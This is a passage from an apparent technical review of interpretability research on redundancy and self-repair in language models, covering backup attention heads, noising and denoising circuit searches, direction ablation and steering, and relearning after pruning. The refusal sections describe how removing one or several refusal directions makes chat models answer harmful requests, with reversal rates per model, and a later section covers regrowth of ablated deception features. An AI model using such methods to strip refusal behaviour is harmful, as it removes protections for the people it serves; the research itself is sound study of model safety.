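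Here sⱼ is the position's attention weight, gⱼ is how much the final logit changes with that weight, and the sum runs over all the other positions k. If every position with a sizeable weight has the same g, the differences are zero and so is the gradient, even if those positions together have a large effect on the logit.

Edin and colleagues correct this with a method called GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), which recalculates the softmax at a higher temperature to make the weights more even, then uses the new weights in the gradient. With weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, for instance, the only product that counts for the first position is 0.495 × 0.01, or about 0.005. At their temperature of 2, the weights become about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.07, and the product rises to about 0.03. GIM also holds the normalisation scale fixed and corrects for double counting where the network multiplies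 two quantities that depend on the same input.

Edin and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in every text they tested, with an average of 65 to 1,200 instances per text, depending on the model and dataset. On a public benchmark that measures how well the selected parts perform a task by themselves, GIM averaged 2.13 across four models, compared with 1.56 for the next best method tested on all four and 0.93 for uncorrected gradients. On a second measure, which ignores whether a component helps or harms, GIM scored about the same as the next best method.

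These corrections mainly help find parts whose importance is hidden by compensation. They cannot reveal a completely idle backup, because its gradient is zero along every route to the output. That probably explains why AtP* found few of the name movers' backups in the intact network, while Gong and colleagues found most of them by comparing AtP* scores before and after the removal.

### Searching from both directions

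*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach, which needs no primary set and combines two interventions, noising and denoising. In noising, the researcher runs the network on a normal text and replaces one activation at a time with its value from an altered text, such as one with a different name. In denoising, the researcher runs the network on the altered text and restores one activation at a time to its value from the normal text.

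Each intervention suits a different way of combining two parts:

| How the parts combine | Noising one part | Denoising one part |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | No change | Output returns |
| Both are needed (AND) | Output is lost | No change |
| Their contributions add up (ADDER) | Part of the output is lost | Part of the output returns |

Noising finds every part of an AND combination but misses parts of an OR combination, and denoising does the opposite. Most automated searches use only noising. If such a search removes parts one after another, it discards the first part of an OR pair because removing it doesn't change the output. The output then depends on the other part, so the search keeps whichever part it tests last.

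Chen and colleagues run both kinds of search on the connections between components and compare the results. They classify a connection as OR if only denoising finds it, as AND if only noising does, and as ADDER if both do. This works only when the two searches return about the same number of connections. Otherwise, the longer list contains extra ADDER connections that the method would misclassify.

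In GPT-2 small, on the name task, almost all connections classified as OR came from components with the same role, while AND connections usually came from components with different roles. We would expect this if OR connections link backups and AND connections link successive steps.

The combined search also gave more repeatable results. Chen and colleagues ran each search 30 times with different random settings. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the name task, two results from the combined search differed by fewer connections than two results from noising alone. The difference was about 22 connections smaller with a method that removes connections one by one, and about 90 smaller with a method that learns which ones to keep.

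Removing a circuit found by the combined search hurt task performance more than removing one of the same size found by noising alone. But when Chen and colleagues kept each circuit and disabled the rest of the network, the two kinds of circuit performed about equally well. They describe the value of their method as mainly theoretical so far.

Denoising may also be better at finding parallel paths than at finding idle backups. When the text has different names, the name movers still copy a name. A backup that acts only when the name movers are absent could stay idle in that run, and restoring its normal activation would then do little.

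### How much redundancy there is

A behaviour can extend far beyond the parts most clearly linked to it, as research on induction heads shows. In its test of how much models benefit from a repeated block of random tokens, described earlier, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* ablated both five induction heads in each model and a larger group that contains most or all of them. The paper had identified this group from the weights alone, by checking which heads write to the residual stream in directions that other heads read from.

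| Model | Benefit lost: five induction heads | Rest of the group | Whole group (number of heads) | Random heads outside the group, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% (30) | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% (47) | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% (184) | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% (32) | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% (25) | 6.9% |
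| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% (443) | 2.9% |

A loss above 100% means that the model predicted the second copy of the block worse than the first.

The highest loss from ablating five heads, 63.7%, is unreliable. It comes from GPT-Neo, where ablating 32 random heads outside the group destroyed almost exactly as much. That model seems to be fragile in general, and the paper treats its result as a caveat. The next highest loss, 60.8% in GPT-2 small, has a better control, because ablating random sets of five heads from the same layers typically destroyed only 0.5%, and at most 1.4%. The random sets in the table are the size of the whole group, so they are weak evidence of what ablating five random heads would do in the other models.

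The paper chose the five "strongest" heads by how much they attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one, not by their effect on the output. The tiny losses in GPT-2 medium and large could therefore mean that other heads do the same work or take it over, or that some of the chosen heads contribute little despite their clear attention pattern.

Ablations in GPT-2 small show both OR-like and AND-like relations in the same group of 30 heads. The group consists of five induction heads, a head that passes along the previous token, and 24 others. Ablating the previous-token head alone removed 1.9% of the benefit, and ablating the 24 others removed 13.5%. Ablating all 25 together removed 72.9%, nearly five times the sum of the separate losses. Either part of this set can apparently work without much of the other. This counts against Rushing and Nanda's impression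 that nothing makes up for the loss of a previous-token head, although the behavioural score does not show whether the other heads changed or were already doing the work.

The losses from removing the five induction heads and from removing the other 25 show the opposite pattern. They add up to 133.7%, well above the 94.7% from removing both sets together, which suggests that much of the benefit needs both. This is consistent with an AND relation, and it makes sense because induction heads use the signal from previous-token heads. Someone could therefore disable copying in this model by attacking either step, but would have to remove most of the components that can perform that step.

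### Which part is responsible when either would do

If two parts can each produce an output alone, it is unclear which of them caused it. Edin and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot would have been fatal. The prisoner would have survived only if neither soldier had fired, so testing what would have happened without each shot separately suggests that neither soldier caused the death.

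One answer is to assign responsibility to the pair and measure it by ablating both parts together. Another is to divide responsibility between them. Neuron Shapley, a 2020 method by Ghorbani and Zou, averages a component's effect over many combinations of other components being present or absent. Under this method, each soldier gets half of the responsibility, because stopping him changes the outcome only if the other does not fire.

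Backups complicate this because the primary component and its backup often do different things. In the small network from the proof, ablating either one alone doesn't change the output, but ablating both removes it. The pattern is the same as with the soldiers, so the averaging method would give each component half of the responsibility, even though the primary component supplied the entire output. This is a case of preemption, in which one sufficient cause acts and keeps another from acting. Chen and colleagues list preemption among the reasons an incomplete circuit can miss a key mechanism.

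Ablation results alone cannot distinguish preemption, where one component produces the answer and a backup would do so only in its absence, from overdetermination, where both produce the answer and either would be enough. Direct effects can, because they measure what each component contributed in a given run. In the intact GPT-2 small, the name mover heads contributed far more of the margin than their backups did, so they were mainly responsible for the model's answer.

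Edin and colleagues conclude that the right measure depends on the causal question. They recommend the joint effect if an intervention would change several interacting parts at once, and the individual effect otherwise. They acknowledge that their own method assumes the first case. What each part contributed matters most for explaining why a model gave an answer. The joint effect matters for removing a behaviour, and an engineer has to target idle backups too, even if they contributed nothing to the answers that prompted the removal.

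## Removing or adding a direction

Researchers often link a disposition, such as refusing dangerous requests, to a direction in activation space that many components can write to and read from. Such a disposition rarely depends on a single head or neuron. Researchers remove the direction from the residual stream, or steer the model by adding more of it, and later layers can respond to either change. A disposition may also lie along several directions, so if it survives the removal of one, the cause may be the remaining directions rather than compensation.

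### What projection removes

To remove a direction from an activation vector x, a researcher subtracts the part of x that lies along it. If r is the direction, scaled to length 1, the result is

x′ = x − (x · r)r

The dot product x · r is the amount of r in x. For example, if r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), the amount of r in x is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. To remove it, the researcher subtracts 2r = (1.2, 1.6), which leaves x′ = (0.8, −0.6). The amount of r is now 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, and the part of x perpendicular to r is unchanged. Steering instead adds a multiple of r, replacing x with x + αr. With α = 3, the amount of r rises from 2 to 5.

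Projecting out a direction r is a form of zero ablation, and zero is as arbitrary a value for a direction as it is for an attention head. Suppose the amount of r is 3 on a request that a model refuses and 1 on a similar request that it answers. Setting the amount to 0 overshoots the value for the answered request. By the formula of Ahmad and colleagues, the dose is −2, which means the opposite signal at twice its natural strength.

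### Why removal at one layer may fail

Projection changes the stream at one point, but every later layer still adds to it. A later layer can write the direction again if it gets the necessary information from elsewhere. In the example, the projection leaves one unit of s = (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to r. If activations that contain a lot of r usually also contain a lot of s, a later layer can read s and write r.

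Suppose a later layer adds two units of r for every unit of s. It also does this in the intact network, where the total is 4.

| Run | Amount of r before the later layer | Amount the later layer adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| r removed, later layer unchanged | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| r removed, later layer compensates | 0 | 3 | 3 |

If the later layer still adds 2, the removal didn't affect that layer's contribution. Self-repair requires the layer to add more than before. The direction reappears in the stream in both cases, so its reappearance alone doesn't show whether self-repair occurred.

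Projecting r out again after every layer stops the network from passing any information along r, but s can still carry related information to the output. If the researcher edits only some positions in the text, attention heads can also bring the information back from the unedited positions.

### What linear erasure guarantees

Linear concept erasure aims to change activations so that no linear readout can recover a concept. A linear readout is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant. Belrose and colleagues published an exact method, LEACE, in 2023. It makes the average activation the same for texts with the concept and texts without it.

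A linear readout gives each activation the score w · x + b, so its average score over a group of texts depends only on the group's average activation. If two groups have the same average activation, they also have the same average score. Under the usual convex loss functions, the readout then can't have a lower loss than one that always gives that average score. Projecting out the difference between the two average activations makes them equal. LEACE makes them equal while changing the activations as little as possible.

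Nonlinear readouts can still recover the concept. Suppose one coordinate is always 0 on texts without the concept, and +1 or −1 equally often on texts with it. Both averages are 0, so the condition holds, yet the coordinate's absolute value identifies the concept. Two neurons in a later MLP layer could compute that absolute value, one responding to positive values and the other to negative ones. The guarantee also applies only at the layer where the researcher erased the concept, and only to texts like those used to measure the averages.

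Erasing information doesn't by itself show whether the network was using it. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests this by erasing a property and checking whether the model's predictions change. If they don't, the network may never have used the property, or later layers may have recovered it from what was left. The weights stay fixed during these tests, whereas a network trained with a direction removed can learn another way to do the task.

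### One refusal direction or several

Refusal is the disposition researchers have studied most closely with these methods. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction largely controls it. Removing this direction made chat models answer harmful requests they would otherwise have refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

Later work confirmed that the direction has a strong effect, but it is not the only one that does. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for other directions with the same two effects and found cones of them. A cone consists of a few perpendicular vectors and every combination of them with non-negative weights. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions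 grew, more of the directions they sampled from a cone had only a weak effect. This happened at fewer dimensions in smaller models, perhaps because their residual streams are narrower.

The original direction also seems to represent something besides refusal. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed it from Gemma 2 9B, the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell from 61.1 to 52.8. When they instead removed a direction they had optimised to limit side effects, the score fell only to 56.7.

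Perpendicular directions are not necessarily separate mechanisms. Five perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine similarity of about 0.45 to a sixth, so all five could act through whatever the sixth controls. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that perpendicular directions influence each other. Removing one cannot change the amount of the other at the same point in the residual stream, but it weakened the other in later layers, whichever of the two was removed.

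Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that pass a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity to the activations unchanged at every layer. They found several such directions, and removing any of the first few reduced refusals clearly more than removing a random vector did. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together reduced refusals further. Adding text to a prompt could also weaken one of these directions, so inputs can change it without direct edits to the activations. The researchers conclude that refusal has several independent mechanisms, but note that they optimised all the directions towards the same target answers, which may have limited how different the mechanisms could be.

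#### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are too vague, or that need abilities they lack. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular.

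Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect. Gemma-2-9B then refused at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which had a weaker effect in Llama and almost none on the refusal rate in Qwen. The style of refusal differed between directions. One made the model stress that it is not human, another produced short expressions of confusion, and others produced moral judgements or professional disclaimers.

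Removal gave a different picture. The table shows how many of the harmful requests that each model had refused it no longer refused afterwards.

| Model | After removing one category's direction | After removing one direction computed from all 11 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0–14.1% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.1–39.1% | 69.5% |
| Qwen-7B | 0.9–73.5% | 87.1% |

Geometry alone could explain part of this contrast. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, steering by adding 10 units of one also adds 5 units of the other. But projecting out one of them leaves √(1 − 0.5²), or 87%, of the other's length. Several directions can therefore appear to be the same in steering experiments even when removal experiments show that they are distinct.

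Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for a shared cause. This is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. These entries, called features or latents, are often easier to interpret than neurons. The researchers found a small core of features that recurred across categories and a larger set tied to particular topics or styles. According to them, each refusal direction is a different mixture of the same core features and some of the more specific ones.

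Some features in such a mixture don't affect the decision. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) broke down the refusal direction of one small model into features for hedging, officialese, politeness and apology, among others. The direction's causal effect came only from the feature that produces the usual first word of a refusal. The hedging feature best distinguished refusals from wrong answers, so anyone using correlation to decide which feature to remove would have chosen the wrong one.

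#### What remains after a removal

Joad and colleagues removed each direction at every layer, so no later layer could restore it. Any refusal that survived must have reached the output along other directions. This was self-repair if those directions grew stronger in response to the removal, but if they had only their normal strength, the removal was incomplete.

Most of the evidence points to incomplete removal. The categories have different directions in the intact model, so removing one leaves much of the others in place. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one of two perpendicular directions weakened the other in later layers, whereas self-repair would have strengthened it. Representationally independent directions, by definition, don't change when another is removed, so they are a case of redundancy.

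Self-repair in the strict sense may also occur. Joad and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Prakash and colleagues that found "hydra" features of refusal, which stay dormant unless someone suppresses earlier features. The experiments by Joad and colleagues can't show this, because they measured whether the model refused and not which features became more active.

How much refusal remains is also uncertain. Joad and colleagues report that removing the main safety direction nearly ended refusals on safety grounds but left roughly 30 to 50% of the refusals of vague or unsupported requests. On the mixed set of harmful requests used for the table, however, removing that direction reversed only 1.8 to 14.1% of refusals, depending on the model. These results are hard to reconcile, since more than half of the 11 categories concern safety. In either case, as with the ablated name movers, a zero reading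 along the removed direction doesn't show that the behaviour has gone.

### How an added vector fades

When a researcher adds a vector to the residual stream, later layers may cancel some of it. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added vectors for concepts such as origami and betrayal to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then compared the stream at each layer with and without the addition. Over successive layers, the cosine similarity between the two streams returned towards 1, and the amount of the added vector in the stream decayed roughly exponentially. The researchers conclude that the network actively weakens the disturbance.

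A rise in cosine similarity back toward 1 is weak evidence that later layers correct the disturbance. Suppose the original stream has length 10 and the added vector is perpendicular to it with length 6. The cosine similarity between the original and altered streams is then 0.86. If later layers lengthen the original stream to 40 and leave the added vector unchanged, the similarity rises to 0.99, even though no layer has corrected the disturbance.

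The decline in the amount of the vector is better evidence. The residual stream is a sum, so an added vector stays in it unless later components write in the opposite direction. But this need not be error correction, since Patrawala and colleagues found that layers in Llama 3 tend to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote even without an intervention. Hahami and colleagues report no comparison with a random vector, or with the same concept arising naturally from the text, so any signal in this model may decay in the same way.

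A vector can also fade after it has had an effect. In one test, the researchers added a vector at layer 2 to one of five sentences and recorded which sentence gained the most attention from the end of the text. For all 32 heads in layer 3, it was the altered sentence every time. Accuracy declined with depth but still averaged 37% in layers 20 to 31, compared with 20% by chance. In a version with ten sentences, the model named the altered one in up to 88% of cases, compared with 10% by chance.

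This worked only when the researchers added the vector in an early layer. They attribute the failure of late additions partly to the fading, but a vector added at layer 20 has fewer layers left to weaken it than one added at layer 2. Their other explanation, that the model needs many layers to turn the disturbance into an answer, is more convincing because the right answer emerged only gradually between layers 4 and 20 after an early addition.

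Hahami and colleagues also show how easily an experimenter can overestimate what a model detects. In their experiment, the added vector made the model more inclined to say yes to any question. The strongest addition at the first layer raised "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 logits when the model was asked whether it had noticed an added thought, and by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Because of this bias, the model seemed to be right 97.3% of the time when asked about the added thought.

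### Stable regions

A network may also barely respond to a small change. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues tested this in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took two prompts' activations at the last position after the first layer and moved from one to the other in small steps. At each step they ran the remaining layers and measured how far the final activation had moved from that of the first prompt.

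For unrelated prompts, the output stayed nearly constant as the input began to move from one prompt towards the other, jumped somewhere near the middle and then levelled off. One such pair was "The house at the end of the street was" followed by "very" or by "in", which lead to different next words. For similar prompts, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the change in the smallest model's output was nearly proportional to the distance moved between the inputs. Janiak and colleagues conclude that similar prompts share a stable region, within which small changes have little effect, and that the jump marks the boundary between two regions.

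The pattern comes from training. The curves were almost straight in networks with random weights and became sharper with more training. They were also sharper in larger models, measured over 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. The regions are also large, since hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B switched between positive and negative values while its output jumped once. The researchers saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, although a 2026 study found such plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

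These jumps contrast with the nearly linear response of counterweights, but the experiments measure different things. Ahmad and colleagues followed single units as one signal weakened, whereas Janiak and colleagues changed the whole activation at one position and let almost the entire network respond. Because of the stable regions, a direction may still matter when changed by a larger amount, even if adding or removing a little of it leaves the output unchanged.

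### Whether correction is specific to features

Stable regions could arise because networks correct errors. If features overlap in superposition, as many researchers believe, each active feature interferes slightly with the others. To compute reliably, a network would have to suppress this interference but still respond to real features. It should therefore be more sensitive to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change along a mixture of two.

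Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction. They turned the activation at an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant, and measured how far the stream moved near the end of the network. The angle at which this movement passed a threshold shows how sensitive the network is to that direction. They repeated the measurement for mixtures of two directions and fitted the results with the equation

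(a/A)ᵖ + (b/B)ᵖ = 1

Here a and b are the amounts of the two directions in the mixture at the threshold, and A and B are the amounts needed when each direction acts alone. If p = 2, only the overall size of the change matters, once each direction is scaled by its own threshold. If p is above 2, a mixture needs a larger change than a pure direction.

If each direction alone reaches the threshold at an amount of 1, an even mixture reaches it when a = b = 2^(−1/p), a total change of √2 × 2^(−1/p). The last column below shows how far this total exceeds 1, calculated from the mean values of p in Gemma-2-9B.

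| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra change needed for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast between matched prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4.3% |
| Directions optimised for a large response | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3.3% |
| Difference between random prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 0.8% |
| Main directions of variation in activations | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
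| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

The first three types are candidates for real features. Contrast directions, for instance, come from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The difference between random prompts is the strictest control, because the researchers built it the same way but without a shared concept. The result for contrast directions held in five other models and with different layers, thresholds or measures of the response.

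The preference for feature directions is consistent but small. It may be larger for the features a network uses, since the candidate directions only approximate them. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. Rotating the contrast directions towards random ones in Gemma also reduced p, from about 2.4 to 2.0.

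Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that, instead of correcting errors, the network may be robust to small changes in general, or may return unusual activations to the range that ordinary text produces. In their preliminary experiments, some directions with a high p did not behave like features. For steering, the result suggests that the network resists a vector aligned with a real feature slightly less than an arbitrary mixture. It does not show whether a network restores a removed feature.

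### Recovery in the middle of an answer

Steering can change the start of an answer without controlling the rest. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain ordinary tasks and added a feature unrelated to the question at every token. They adjusted each feature's strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Another language model scored the answers and counted a new attempt only when the steered model explicitly started again, for example with "wait, that's not right".

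Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers. The last attempt scored higher than the first in about half of these, or 3.8% of all answers. In one case, the question was about calculating probability and the added feature concerned body positions. The model began by writing about standing, sitting and lying, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave an explanation of probability that scored 75. The steering still had some effect, since this explanation included an irrelevant law of optics.

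The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, restarted successfully in less than 1% of answers. The researchers can't tell whether size, architecture or training explains the difference. Their measure also misses answers in which a model returns to the topic without saying so.

The steering had to be moderately strong, because steering that was too weak left little to correct and steering that was too strong made the text repetitive. Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to stop and return to the topic when it noticed a digression raised its restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same.

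#### What the controls rule out

Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 answers, so restarting was not their general behavior. The restarts also did not depend on how the researchers had obtained the vectors. With vectors taken from Wikipedia topics instead of a sparse autoencoder, the models restarted successfully in 3.6% of 278 answers.

McKenzie and colleagues then looked for features involved in the restarts and selected 26 whose activity differed between answers paired with the right question and answers paired with a wrong one. Setting all 26 to zero reduced the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, a cut of about 25%, and the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. The quality of first attempts hardly changed. Ablating random features that were equally active did not reduce successful restarts, so general damage does not explain the drop. On 20 new questions, ablating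 the 26 features reduced successful restarts by 30 to 45%.

However, the 26 features don't cleanly detect digressions, because about half were more active on answers that fitted the question. Ablating either half reduced successful restarts. Three quarters of the restarts remained after the ablation, and the experiment doesn't show whether other features compensated or had been contributing all along.

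Another control tested whether a restart requires the model to detect the steering itself. The researchers gave an unsteered copy of Llama-3.3-70B the off-topic beginning of a steered answer and let it continue. It restarted 7.0 to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. On the same questions, the steered model restarted 2 to 3% of the time, and about half of those restarts succeeded. Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, and continued steering makes recovery harder.

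It is less clear why the model stays on topic after the restart, while the steering continues. McKenzie and colleagues compared three kinds of text produced under steering, using 447 cases of recovery:

| Text scored | Average relevance score |
|---|---|
| Steered answer without a prepared beginning | 8.7 |
| Steered continuation of a prepared on-topic beginning | 30.4 |
| Text after the model's own restart | 54.5 |

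On-topic text just before the continuation accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The other half might come from internal resistance to the steering, or from the model's own correction being better context than the prepared text. Selection may also contribute, because a restart counts as a recovery only if it improved the answer, while the other texts were not selected for success.

#### How this differs from self-repair

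Self-repair takes place within one forward pass and needs no visible mistake. The restarts in Llama-3.3-70B, by contrast, happen over many tokens and partly because of the model's own output. Steering changes the text, and the model then receives that text as input and corrects it. Comparing the direct effects of components on one token would miss this kind of recovery, as would testing only the first sentence of an answer.

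Self-repair stops when the ablation ends, but a correction the model writes stays in the text and influences everything that follows. When McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction, the model restarted its answers more often under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer did not rise.

It is unclear how far these results apply to steering a disposition. McKenzie and colleagues excluded more abstract features from their tests because models have trouble detecting their influence as abnormal. A feature for cooking terms produces an obvious digression in an answer about tidying a closet, but a changed goal may produce text that looks entirely relevant, leaving the model nothing to correct. They have not tested steering towards harmful content or changes in honesty, and they point out that a model that resists steering cannot distinguish harmful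 interventions from beneficial ones.

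## Retraining after a part has been removed

Self-repair leaves the weights unchanged, but if training resumes after a part is removed, weight updates can restore the lost function. Some researchers delete a part once and then train the damaged network as usual. Others keep a part disabled throughout training, so the network has to learn without it.

### Deleting a concept and training again

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tried to remove the concept of location names from three small language models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2. They trained each model for three passes through the data to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. They then ranked the neurons by how closely they were tied to locations, comparing each neuron's average activation on location words with its average on other words. Finally, they set the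 weights of the top half to zero and retrained the model on the same task.

The table gives the average F1 over three runs. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of true names the model finds. For the control in the last column, the researchers pruned the same number of neurons at random.

| Stage | DistilBERT, location neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, location neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
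|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 4 epochs | 0.924 | 0.472 | 0.402 |
| 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all of its ability but came within 0.022 of its original score after two epochs of retraining. In a run where Lo and colleagues scored location names separately, F1 on those names fell from 0.959 to 0.049, then rose to 0.941 after two epochs.

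However, the deletion was imprecise. Without half of its neurons, DistilBERT could barely find names of any kind. Pruning the half most closely tied to person names had almost the same effect. The overall score was 0.037 after pruning and rose to 0.905 after two epochs of retraining. Retraining therefore repaired a badly damaged network rather than one missing a single concept.

In DistilGPT2, pruning the location neurons did little harm, and the retrained model scored well above the original. The original model had apparently not finished learning the task after three epochs, so part of the improvement came from ordinary learning.

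### Where the concept returned

Lo and colleagues ranked the neurons again after retraining and recorded which layers held the ones most responsive to locations. In DistilBERT, the share of these neurons in the last two layers fell from 41% before pruning to 25% after retraining, corrected for the number of neurons left in each layer. The share in layers 2 to 4 rose from 35% to 53%. In GPT-2, these neurons ended up spread fairly evenly across the layers.

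This ranking only compares neurons with each other, so some neurons rank highest even in a network that has lost the concept. The recovered F1 is the evidence that the concept returned, and the ranking suggests where it is strongest.

Even that is uncertain for DistilGPT2. The last layer of the intact model held 26% of the responsive neurons in the experiment with location neurons, but 7% in the experiment with random pruning. These starting points should have been nearly the same, yet they differ by as much as the shift that the researchers attribute to retraining.

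Some of the neurons that took over the concept had responded to related words before. One neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT originally responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, its top words were "Palestinian", "Maltese", "Egyptian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus". After eight epochs, "Bronze" had returned, alongside "Maltese" and "Malaysian", so the neuron responded to both its old concept and the new one. Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were "primed" to relearn the concept, but they warn against drawing a firm link because many neurons don't fit the pattern. In DistilGPT2, most neurons kept a similar meaning whether or not they took over the concept.

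Regrowth can also mislead an experimenter who removes a function repeatedly. In *Cyclic Ablation* (2025), researchers repeatedly used a sparse autoencoder to ablate features linked to deception, then fine-tuned the model to bring deception back. At first they kept blocking the features found in the first round. But fine-tuning changed the model's activations so much that the old dictionary of features no longer fit them, and the model's ability to predict text collapsed.

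The researchers' score for remaining deception also turned out to be too low, because it covered only new features, and training could move the function back onto features they had already counted as removed. They corrected this by setting all previously ablated features to zero whenever they calculated the score.

### What a fast return shows

Whether recovery within two epochs is fast depends on how long a similar network that never had the function takes to learn it. Suppose an edited network needs 100 training steps to reach a certain score. If the comparison network also needs 100 steps, nothing left in the edited network helped it recover. If the comparison network needs 1,000 steps, something left in the edited network shortened training by 900 steps.

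Retraining a network after pruning random parts shows how quickly it recovers from damage in general. Comparing this with its recovery from targeted pruning is fair only if both kinds of pruning do about the same amount of damage.

The pruned model took two epochs to reach 0.915, which is not obviously faster than learning the task for the first time, although it had only half of its neurons. Lo and colleagues did not train a network that had never learned the task, so the closest comparison is their first round of training, in which DistilBERT reached 0.937 after three epochs.

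The researchers tested random pruning only in DistilGPT2, and they conclude that rapid recovery is specific to the removal of concept neurons. The scores don't support this well. Random pruning lowered DistilGPT2's score by 0.224, while pruning the location neurons lowered it by only 0.049. In the first two epochs of retraining, the randomly pruned model gained 0.111 and the model without its location neurons gained 0.069. The latter returned to its original score sooner because it had much less to recover.

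Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, made the comparison with a network that never had the function. They trained one model on English and Korean text and a second, the oracle, on English alone. They then fine-tuned the first model until its outputs matched the oracle's almost perfectly on both languages, and trained a third, randomly initialized model to match the oracle in the same way. All three models then behaved alike, although only the first had ever learned Korean.

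When the researchers trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, the one that had once known the language learned it much faster than the other two. The network with random starting weights learned about as slowly as the oracle. The same happened with arithmetic, where the oracle had learned to add and subtract but not to multiply or divide. In both settings, the gap appeared at every learning rate the researchers tried.

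The outputs were nearly identical before retraining, so the head start must have come from something in the weights that did not show in the outputs. In the language test, the bilingual model had trained on twice as much text as the oracle, which might have helped it learn anything new. The amount of text can't explain the arithmetic result, because the oracle in that test trained on extra English text in place of the missing problems.

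A faster return than in such a control is good evidence that usable traces remained, but it does not show that the same mechanism came back. Lee and colleagues measured scores, not components, so the relearned Korean could have used old parts, new ones or a mixture.

### Why a missing piece can return quickly

Many functions need several parts working together, and when an edit removes one, the parts left intact can speed up its relearning. The traces are therefore not necessarily remains of the deleted part.

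Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, illustrate how such parts learn together with a small model in which the output is a product of three learned quantities. A simplified version uses three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, whose product should be 1. The loss is

loss = ½(1 − abc)²

Training changes *a* at a rate proportional to how steeply the loss falls as *a* grows, which is

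(1 − abc) × bc

If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is 0.999 × 0.01, or about 0.01. The numbers barely change for a long time, because increasing one hardly helps while the other two are small. If *b* and *c* are 1 and only *a* is 0.1, the rate is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, about 90 times as high. Deleting *a* from a fully trained network would leave it in roughly this second situation.

Real networks show a similar effect. Singh and colleagues trained small transformers on a task that needs induction heads, which depend on previous-token heads in the layer before. When the whole network had to learn, the loss stayed level for a long time and then fell over about 200,000 training iterations. When they supplied the first layer's finished computation from the start, the fall took about 75,000 iterations. When they supplied everything except the final copying step, the loss fell smoothly from the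 beginning.

The experiments supplied these parts to untrained networks and did not delete anything from trained ones. Still, the results suggest that a network can quickly relearn a single component removed from a chain. Even if it reappears quickly, the relearned component might be entirely new.

### Suppressed, deleted or never learned

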